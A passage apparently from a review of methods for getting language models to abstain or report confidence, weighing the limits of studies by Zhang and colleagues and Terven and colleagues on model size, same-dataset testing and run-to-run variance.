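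These comparisons also include no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Leading assistants may estimate their own uncertainty much better, which could improve both learned abstention and confidence scores. Their developers also train them on far more varied material than a few thousand trivia questions.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, which suits both probes and abstention training. Users ask unfamiliar questions, so the more useful method would be the one that works better on them. Terven and colleagues' NQ-Open test gives only weak evidence of which method that is. The best reinforcement-learning version scored between the learned selector and calibrated P(True), but the effect of the training changes varied too much from run to run to give that ranking much weight.
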